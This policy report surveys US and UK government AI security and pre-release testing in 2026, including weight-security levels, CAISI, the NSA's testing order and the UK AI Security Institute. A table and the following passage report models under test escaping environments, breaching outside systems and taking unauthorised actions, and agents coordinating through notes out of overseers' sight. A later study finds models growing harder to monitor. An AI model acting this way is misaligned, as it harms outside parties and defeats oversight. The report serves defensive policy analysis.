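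The US Tech Force, OPM's fellowship programme, has a different purpose. Its first 1,000 fellows were to be early-career engineers, data scientists, project managers and AI experts, as journalist Clare Duffy reported at its launch. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* describes a demanding timetable, with a pilot group by spring 2026 and the first full cohort starting by September. By comparison, the previous administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in a year, and the US Digital Corps had 70 fellows in its 2024 cohort.

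The 1,000 places are a target, and most fellows will not be specialists in frontier models. The fellows could still make a reserve more useful, because agencies need permanent staff who can tell which outside expert to call and check the expert's advice.

A smaller arrangement may be the most practical for now. Small Wars Journal reports that the NSA has brought in cleared AI specialists to help test and strengthen commercial models, in an arrangement involving Anthropic's engineers. This gives the agency people who know a particular model, but it works only while the government and the company are on good terms. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that such relations can break down.

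### Five levels of security for model weights

Officials also need to know how well developers protect their models. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, proposed a scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It identified 38 ways of attacking a developer to steal weights, and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each should usually stop:

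| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
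| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

At level 5, a company has to assume that an intelligence service will bribe or threaten employees, break into buildings and tamper with equipment before delivery. Very few people should have access to the weights, and no one person should be able to copy them. The company would need to vet these people and watch for signs that someone was pressuring them. The building would need guards, device inspections and protection against equipment that picks up signals leaking from computers. The weights would stay on an isolated network, on hardware designed to run the model without releasing the weights. RAND expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach this level.

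Limiting how fast data can leave the network helps at lower levels too. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second, it would take about 93 days, which gives the company far longer to notice. The limit works because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. But a company that serves millions of customers sends out too many answers to set a very low limit, and a thief could try to hide stolen data among them.

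Level 5 is hard to combine with selling access to a model over the internet. A company could keep its strongest internal model in isolation and protect its public products less strictly. This would slow development somewhat, because researchers improving the isolated model would have to work inside the secure building.

Companies have publicly set lower targets. When Anthropic adopted stronger protections in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but not states that specifically target the company. This is close to RAND's third level. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended levels 2 to 4 depending on a model's abilities, with level 4 only for systems that could automate AI research. These documents describe goals, and outsiders can't tell from them how well a company would withstand a determined attacker.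 NSPM-11 offers joint research on security that "the private sector cannot undertake alone", which suggests that companies' security still needs to improve.

### Two security cases from October 2026

On 9 October police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The case therefore does not establish that a spy worked at OpenAI or that a foreign government was involved.

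The allegation is still a useful test of the security levels. Executives discuss research plans, unreleased models and perhaps security measures, so a recording could be valuable to a rival even if the weights were safe. A background check might not prevent someone from making one, because it mainly examines a person's past. Searching meeting rooms for recording devices would be more direct and much cheaper than clearing the whole staff.

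In the second case, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug-reporting programme. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

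An outsider got in according to both accounts, but they differ on how serious the intrusion was. The startup reportedly needed less than a day, far less than RAND allows even for its second type of attacker. The intrusion is weak evidence of how well Anthropic guards its weights, because nobody has shown that the agents attacked the systems that hold them. But if Cathedral's account of the salary records is right, a foreign intelligence service could have used the same route to find out who works on the most sensitive systems and who might need money. That would help it recruit an insider, so business systems probably deserve more protection than their contents suggest.

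### Government help for developers

Companies can choose whether to join the security partnerships that NSPM-11 ordered. The Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA are responsible for them, and they may include:

- warnings based on intelligence about who is attacking AI companies and how;
- joint exercises in which security teams attack a company's AI systems to find weaknesses;
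- help with vetting employees;
- better physical and cyber security for data centres;
- technical support like that given to defence contractors.

The memorandum mentions "distillation attacks", in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train a rival model. The attacker never accesses the weights, so even protecting the weights at level 5 would not stop this. A company has to spot the suspicious accounts, and may need to share information with other developers if the attacker spreads the questions across several companies' models.

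Companies can't easily buy intelligence warnings. A developer may see one strange login, while the NSA knows that the foreign group behind it tried the same thing at four other companies. But someone at the company must hold a clearance to hear the details, unless the agency can remove the secret parts. Developers therefore need at least a few cleared security staff before an attack.

Help with vetting is harder to assess, because the memorandum does not say what that help would involve. Checking names against intelligence files would be much quicker than a full investigation. Even full investigations might be manageable if companies chose carefully whom to submit. If the leading developers together put forward 2,000 employees, they would add less than 2% to DCSA's backlog of 121,000 cases. But each employee might have to wait eight months before getting access to the model weights.

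The fiscal 2026 defence act adds some firmer rules. Section 1512 requires a Pentagon-wide security policy for AI, which the Congressional Research Service says must address counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, jailbreaks and unauthorised access. According to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), section 1513's security standards for AI the Pentagon buys will become requirements in all relevant contracts. The NSA must also identify weak points in the AI supply chain for its guidance on theft and sabotage under section 6601.

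Kraus sees security as an area where the Pentagon and Congress agree, although the Pentagon's AI strategy is otherwise to remove anything that slows adoption. The contract requirements in section 1513 should have the strongest effect, because a supplier that ignores them could lose business. But they cannot be imposed on a developer that has no defence contract because the Pentagon refuses to buy from it, even though its weights may be just as valuable to a foreign state. NSPM-11 partly addresses this gap. When an agency must end contracts with a company that violates the memorandum's policies, it can grant waivers of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence.

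### Foreign talent and outside scrutiny

One objection to requiring more clearances is that it would drive away people the field needs. If a leading developer required clearances for all research staff, it would have to remove every non-citizen from that work. Some would join less secure companies or go abroad. The United States might then protect its current models but weaken the teams that build the next ones and those that make them safe. Citizenship is also a crude guide to loyalty, because a citizen may steal for money or out of anger at an employer.

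Supporters of wider vetting reasonably answer that stolen weights can't be recalled. If a foreign intelligence service copies a frontier model, it gets the result of years of work by everyone on the team, including the foreign researchers. States can also threaten an employee's relatives at home, so even a loyal employee may become a risk. These are good reasons to restrict who can copy weights, but weaker reasons to restrict research in general, since many researchers can study a model's behaviour or test ways of making it safer without being able to copy it.

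The loss of outside scrutiny is harder to avoid. People with clearances promise to protect secrets for life, and they usually need approval before publishing anything related to their classified work. The government can also withdraw a clearance, so people who depend on one may be less willing to criticise an agency. If officials classify a serious flaw in a commercial model, hospitals and companies that use the model may never learn about it. Keeping the exact method of attack secret makes sense while the developer repairs the flaw, but hiding the flaw's existence mainly protects the developer and the agency from embarrassment.

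Giving security clearances to people at universities and nonprofits would help somewhat. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy expects that safety researchers at nonprofits are more likely to be citizens than researchers at large companies, partly because small organisations find it harder to sponsor visas. Cleared outsiders could check official claims without working for a developer, but they could not tell the public what they found, so they can't fully replace independent tests with published results.

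The best compromise is probably to clear only a few people, chosen by task: those who can copy the weights of the most capable models, a small security team at each developer, and reservists who would need access to intelligence in a crisis. Other researchers could work under ordinary company controls, whatever their nationality. A model with dangerous abilities might later justify clearing more people. Deciding when to do so would require good tests of the model's abilities, and publishing at least a summary of the results would let people without clearance question the decision.

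## How the United States tests models before release

The US government tests frontier models under two overlapping arrangements. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, the earliest from 2024. Since June 2026, Executive Order 14409 has also given the NSA the central role in classified tests of models' hacking ability. No federal law requires developers to submit models for either kind of testing. Even so, in the summer of 2026 the government temporarily took two Anthropic models off the market, and OpenAI held back the general release of one of its own at the government's request.

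### CAISI's mandate, money and staff

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, which President Biden established by executive order in 2023. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and shifted its focus to national security risks and foreign models. It sits inside NIST, the federal standards agency, and has no statute of its own. Many of its tasks come from the 2025 AI Action Plan. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, points out that the plan lists what agencies "should" do and does not legally bind them.

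CAISI's budget is about $15 million a year. Congress appropriated $10 million for fiscal 2026, and the rest comes from a loan that runs out the same year. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for basic evaluations and standards, and $84 million for all its tasks under the Action Plan. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, puts the figure close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

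The administration has requested an increase in CAISI's funding, to $28 million for fiscal 2027 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The same request would cut laboratory funding at NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, from $844 million to $729 million.

Staff numbers are harder to establish. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls the division "tiny". IFP assumes each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 technical employees if CAISI spent nothing on computing power or outside contractors.

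The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, held the post for four days in April 2026. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July, which left NIST's director in charge temporarily, and by November the centre still had no permanent head. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

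CAISI has kept its access to companies throughout. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the government had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do related research. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). This matters because a model that refuses to help with an attack may still be capable of helping, and someone may later find a way around the refusal.

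### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with open weights. Anyone can download such a model, so CAISI needed no agreement with the developer. CAISI (2026) ran the model on rented cloud computers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that the setup worked. It had also committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look weak.

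The suite had nine benchmarks in five fields. These five show the pattern:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult cybersecurity challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software tools in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
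| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in existing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |

DeepSeek reported that the model was roughly level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put it about eight months behind the frontier. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. The model did well on familiar public benchmarks and much worse on PortBench and the semi-private puzzles, whose questions a developer cannot easily train on.

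To get a single figure, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability *θ* and each task as a question with a difficulty *δ*. The probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

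Giving each model one number treats ability as a single thing, but DeepSeek's results varied by subject. It scored 96% or 97% on all three mathematics tests, about as well as the American models, but less than half as high as GPT-5.5 on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity result is therefore more relevant than the eight-month average to an official worried about hacking, although CAISI estimated the cybersecurity score from a sample of the tasks.

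The evaluation also compared costs and found DeepSeek cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. Governments need cost data as much as scores to predict which model foreign companies or hackers will choose.

The report appeared on 1 May. In June, news reports said that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that its work on DeepSeek's security weaknesses had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that CAISI no longer published results on Chinese propaganda in models, although the Action Plan required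 it to.

The halt was partial at first. In July CAISI and UK AISI, its British counterpart, published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The government has good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed list of what a model can attack would help attackers. The benefit of withholding a comparison like the one for DeepSeek is less clear, because it reveals no attack and corrects a rival's overstated claims.

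### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The NSA's tests concern only cyber abilities. Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days to design a process. The text in the Federal Register describes these steps:

1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
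2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building passes the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

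The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. It does not name CAISI, and it requires the lead agencies only to consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director of NIST.

The 30 days in the order run up to the day the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a company planned to share a model with those partners on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The partners would then use it to look for flaws in their own systems, and the order sets no limit on how long they have before the public gets it. Anthropic had already done something similar in the spring, when it delayed releasing its Mythos model and shared a preview with 150 organisations and experts in cyber defence.

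An earlier draft asked for 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before a planned signing ceremony, and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks led the opposition. Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying a release. A company can usually fit a month of testing into its launch preparations, but three months would take up much of the time before its next model.

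The 30 days are optional, but developers cannot refuse the label, as Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, has pointed out. The NSA may share its assessment with the developer "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model is covered without learning why. The order provides no way to appeal.

### The framework nobody can read

The process was ready at about the time the order required. On 3 August a White House official said that the government had finalised the tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The official gave no details of what the tests measure or how the government would report the results. The next day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended a meeting at the White House to go through the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*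 (Forlini, 2026) reports that some smaller companies also came, but a source told Nolan (2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*) that only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

The White House decided not to publish the document, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still secret on 10 September. Outsiders know about it only from people who attended or spoke to those who did. They say the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but defines neither condition clearly. Under the framework, companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Officials from several agencies review it in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's employees may face limits on using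 it in the meantime.

That last provision, a limit on staff access, could be more important than it looks, because a company can use an unreleased model internally for months and most proposals for testing before release don't address this. The limit would address it for up to 30 days, although the company could have used earlier versions freely before that period.

Smaller developers mainly object that the framework appears to leave out open-weight models. Some observers think this helps companies trying to catch up, since they face fewer obstacles. But developers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval, and some do not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. They also worry that a few dominant companies are shaping the rules in private. The exclusion also complicates security, because the strongest Chinese models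 have open weights. The government can test those without anyone's permission after release, as CAISI did with DeepSeek, but by then anyone can download them.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside expert to catch an error. If the benchmarks missed a new kind of attack, a dangerous model would fall below the threshold and hospitals and banks would get no early warning. The paper suggests that government-funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments, because they already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Both proposals seem compatible with keeping the test questions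 secret.

### Is it licensing, or does it bind no one?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, based mostly on two events in June. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which removed them from public access until the company had strengthened their security. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually favours light regulation, also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

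Other critics have the opposite complaint, including Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who wrote that "We can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The order creates no penalty for a company that withholds its model from the testers, submits it late or ignores their findings.

Both complaints can be true, because they concern different powers. The framework compels nobody, but the government can still put pressure on developers through export controls and its role as a customer, and the order limits neither. A developer deciding whether to volunteer will remember what happened to Anthropic, whatever section 3 says about licensing. But the June events took place before the framework existed, so they show what the government could do without it and are weaker evidence of how it works now. A better test would be how the government responded if a developer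 openly declined to take part and then released a covered model. If the government did nothing, the framework would be voluntary in practice too.

The current arrangement is in one respect worse than ordinary licensing, because a licensing law normally sets out what an applicant must show, how long the agency has to decide and how to challenge a refusal in court. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing the other. No published rule would prevent this. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, but it wants Congress to grant that power temporarily, with public disclosure and court review.

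### Testing for danger and testing for fitness

A harmless model can still be bad at a job. Tests for danger measure the most harm a skilled user could do with a model, so evaluators remove its safeguards and try many ways of getting the best performance out of it. Tests for fitness measure how well the model does ordinary work in the form that staff will use, with the safeguards on. An agency that wants a model to summarise benefits claims can learn almost nothing from a high score on hacking challenges about whether the model will leave out a claimant's disability.

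Fitness tests can require a lot of data. To be 95% confident that a model makes a serious error in fewer than one claim in a thousand, an agency would have to test it on about 3,000 representative claims and find no serious errors. Someone would also have to know the right answer to each claim. The agency might have to repeat the test when the vendor replaced the model.

NSPM-11 ordered national security agencies to test AI systems for reliability and control, with standard methods due by 3 October 2026. Common methods should let one agency use another's results instead of repeating the tests. Agencies will still have to decide how many errors are acceptable for each use, because a mistake that wastes an analyst's time could be fatal in a targeting system. The deadline came eight months before the Pentagon has to finish the assessment framework that Congress required in the 2025 defence act,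 so the department may have to revise its methods soon after adopting them.

Two newer efforts can help civilian agencies. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support evaluation when the government buys models for USAi, its shared AI platform. In July 2026 NIST also launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which offers exclusive data for grading models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Testing models on data that developers have not seen should give more accurate results, as it did with PortBench.

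Some government work is hard to test because it has no agreed set of correct answers. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) uses diplomacy as an example. The possible moves in a negotiation are practically unlimited, so a multiple-choice test leaves most of them out. Governments hide what they want and mislead each other about it, so the tester may never learn the correct reading of a situation. Officials also disagree about what counts as success, because a deal that improves security may eliminate jobs at home. Pozniak and Sania screened almost 80,000 publications, mostly by title and abstract, and identified only 12 papers on evaluating AI for such work. Their search could not cover classified evaluations, so the true number may be higher.

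One suggested approach is to break the work into smaller tasks that people then put back together. An agency could test whether a model correctly lists the demands in a foreign government's letter, since a diplomat can check the list, but it could not test in the same way whether the model's proposed reply would prevent a war. This is a sensible start, but a model may do well on every part and still mislead the person who combines them, for example by always presenting the most aggressive reading first.

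### What the 2026 incidents show about test facilities

Testing for danger became a danger itself in 2026, when several models under test reached real people and companies outside:

| Who ran the test | Outcome | How the model got out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models broke into Hugging Face | They escaped from the test environment |
| Anthropic | Models breached outside systems in three cases disclosed by early August | A faulty setup left a connection open |
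| Irregular, a contractor testing Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | The model entered another company's system and made unauthorised changes | A faulty setup left a connection open |
| UK AISI | Two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations | The testers had deliberately allowed internet access |

Nolan reported all four in early August. Khanna adds that Kimi K3 escaped from a third party's test environment the same month.

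The causes call for different remedies. Where a contractor or developer had set up the network wrongly, the model did not need to defeat any barrier, and a check by someone who had not built the environment might well have caught the fault. The safest default is a network with no outside connection, so that one wrong setting cannot open a path. An actual escape is harder to prevent because the model may be better than the designers at finding weaknesses. They need more than one barrier, and someone who can stop the test when the first one fails.

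Staff can stop a test in time only if they notice that something is wrong. OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face incident back to early May, when agents working on an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another inside the company. The agents later used notes to divide up work. The company did not disclose the breach until July. When many agents run for weeks, people cannot read everything they write, so a facility needs automatic monitoring that alerts staff during the test. UK AISI is now building this kind of monitoring and new network controls.

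The British case involves a dilemma. Evaluators want to know what a model would do in realistic conditions, but a model that cannot reach the internet may look less capable than it is. One answer is to build convincing copies of websites and companies inside the closed network, though this is expensive and the copies will never be perfect. If testers do allow live access, they should limit it to systems whose owners have agreed to take part.

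CAISI and the NSA need these precautions more than most, because they ask for models with the safeguards removed. UK AISI had also switched off some of the models' protections. The high-security environment in the August framework, as attendees describe it, seems designed mainly to stop people from stealing or misusing a model. Detailed login records would not stop the model itself from escaping.

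### Proposals to make testing mandatory

The main idea in Congress is to put testing under a civilian agency with powers set by law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft from a Republican and a Democrat, includes a section on CAISI in its part on frontier AI. Lori Trahan also co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would place oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. She argues that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". An AI Kill Switch Act is also before Congress.

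Two developers have offered Congress their own plans. In June, OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate every frontier model before release. Under its plan, CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the company could release the model. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

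In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology as a close reading of OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) observes that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. If five developers each released a covered model every two months, CAISI would receive 30 a year. A team that spent a month on each model could finish 12, so CAISI would need at least three teams, and more if several companies launched in the same week. With only two teams, even if every developer obeyed the law, six models a year would reach the public without a finished evaluation.

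If a model could not be released until CAISI had finished testing it, the same two teams would fall six models further behind each year. The shortage of testing capacity would then hurt developers, who would wait months through no fault of their own and press for shorter tests. Anthropic's version therefore needs a well-funded evaluator even more than OpenAI's does.

Money alone would not be enough, because some of the tests do not exist yet. OpenAI's plan covers loss of control over AI and the use of AI to improve AI, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure either. Khan also notes that the plan never defines "severe risk", though several of its duties depend on the term. She compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

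OpenAI's plan would replace state laws on frontier AI, including one already in force in California, with federal rules. If Congress cancelled the state laws immediately and CAISI took three years to develop its tests, developers would face almost no binding rules in between. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping the state laws until the federal tests were working.

It would also have to decide who does the testing. OpenAI wants private assessors to carry out yearly audits, but that industry barely exists. Khan thinks the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier developers. That would give CAISI even more work, however, and a startup reaching the frontier for the first time might struggle to afford evaluation unless the government paid. The administration has requested $28 million, only slightly more than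 IFP estimates basic evaluations and standards would cost under the present voluntary system.

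## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research body inside the British government that tests frontier models, often before their release. It has more than 100 technical staff and several times the budget of CAISI, its American counterpart. No British law requires developers to give it their models, and it cannot block the release of a dangerous one. In autumn 2026 it lost early access to new American models for 17 days after the White House asked two developers to withhold them.

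### Origins and resources

Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of Sunak's international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that "security" better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

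The renaming also brought the institute closer to the police and the armed forces. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* lists partners including the Home Office, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence. The institute also gained a team working on criminal misuse of AI.

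In June 2026 the AI Security Institute put its funding at £66 million per financial year. It also had more than £15 million for outside research grants and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The £1.5 billion is the value of national supercomputers that other researchers also use, so it is a poor measure of how much computing the institute gets.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million in October. Spread over three years, for example, the money would raise its annual funding by about 60%, to £106 million.

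The institute pays less than private companies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with bringing top technical people into government in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Keeping them may be harder. In June its website listed Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director and Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist. When MPs held a hearing on AI safety on 13 October, the director was Henry de Zoete, and Irving appeared as co-founder and chief scientist of another organisation, Resolution, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026).

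### Access without a legal right

Companies let the institute test models before launch and give it a privileged view of their development, so it can advise them on safety decisions. Companies have a practical reason to agree, since government specialists may find a flaw while it is still easy to fix. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

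*Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November, says that under this voluntary arrangement a company can release a model without first showing it to the institute. It can also keep quiet about an incident, or go ahead when its own safety assessment is more favourable than the institute's.

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But in the same debate a peer complained that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to withdraw both models from anyone who was not a US citizen.

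On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report described in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The White House wanted US systems to be secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

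A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier access to Mythos and Fable, unless American agencies had finished with those models first. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

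A 17-day delay could use up most of the institute's testing time. If a developer normally handed over a model three weeks before launch, the institute would have four days left to test it.

The Commons committee lists the lack of a statutory right of access to models among ten gaps in British AI policy. A law would help if a company was reluctant to cooperate, but in September the obstacle was the US government. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make early testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. If the US government then forbade an American company to hand the model over, the company would probably stop selling it in Britain, at least for a while, rather than defy its own government.

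### From access to report

Once the institute has a model, its staff test it in several areas, including cyber misuse, the strength of its safeguards, and its ability to act without supervision. Much of this work runs on Inspect, the institute's free software for setting a model tasks and scoring the results. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators also use Inspect, including some in the United States. In a cyber task, an AI agent might have to break into a practice network, and its score would depend on how far it gets. Specialists also try to get round the safeguards by hand.

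The institute tells a model's developer about weaknesses so that the developer can fix them, and it informs ministers and officials about new abilities. It publishes some of its results, often much later and for many models at once. Its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, drew on two years of research on more than 30 systems.

The institute had to change its procedures after its own testing incident, which it reported in August 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its highest-risk cyber tests and then, with help from the NCSC, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It was not ready to resume most testing until the week of 1 October. So even if the White House had not intervened,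 the institute could not have put the models released on 22 September through its highest-risk cyber tests beforehand.

### Findings on hacking, safeguards and monitoring

The 2025 overview found that AI models were rapidly getting better at hacking. The institute grades cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks roughly one time in ten in early 2024 and about half the time in 2025. The length of the tasks they could finish alone, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling about every eight months.

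Practice tasks are easier than most real attacks because nobody is defending the network, so these figures probably overstate what a model could do against a well-run company. They are also a year old, and newer models are more capable. Reports to the NCSC suggest that the trend extends to real attacks. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). That count depends on victims noticing and reporting that an attacker used AI, which they may now do more often.

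The institute also measured how long its specialists needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. This time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable. The extra time will discourage casual users, but a criminal group or a hostile state can easily devote several hours of skilled work to finding a jailbreak, particularly if it then works for many harmful requests.

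The most worrying result for governments that want to use AI agents is that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported this on 2 December 2026. A monitor, often another AI model, reviews an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both, and is meant to block harmful actions. In May the institute had predicted that this kind of oversight would weaken. It then tracked the properties that oversight depends on during its tests of new models, and found that many were weakening, some faster than it had expected. For example, models can solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which gives a monitor less to read.

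The study is fairly strong evidence because the institute made its prediction before it collected the results. It does not mean that monitors have stopped working. But if an agency buys an AI agent today expecting that staff can always read its reasoning after a mistake, that may not be true of the model it receives two years later. Limiting what the agent can access from the start would be safer.

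### What happens to a finding inside government

The institute advises but does not regulate. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister responsible for AI describes its role as building evidence about risks "to inform government decision making" (Narayan, 2026).

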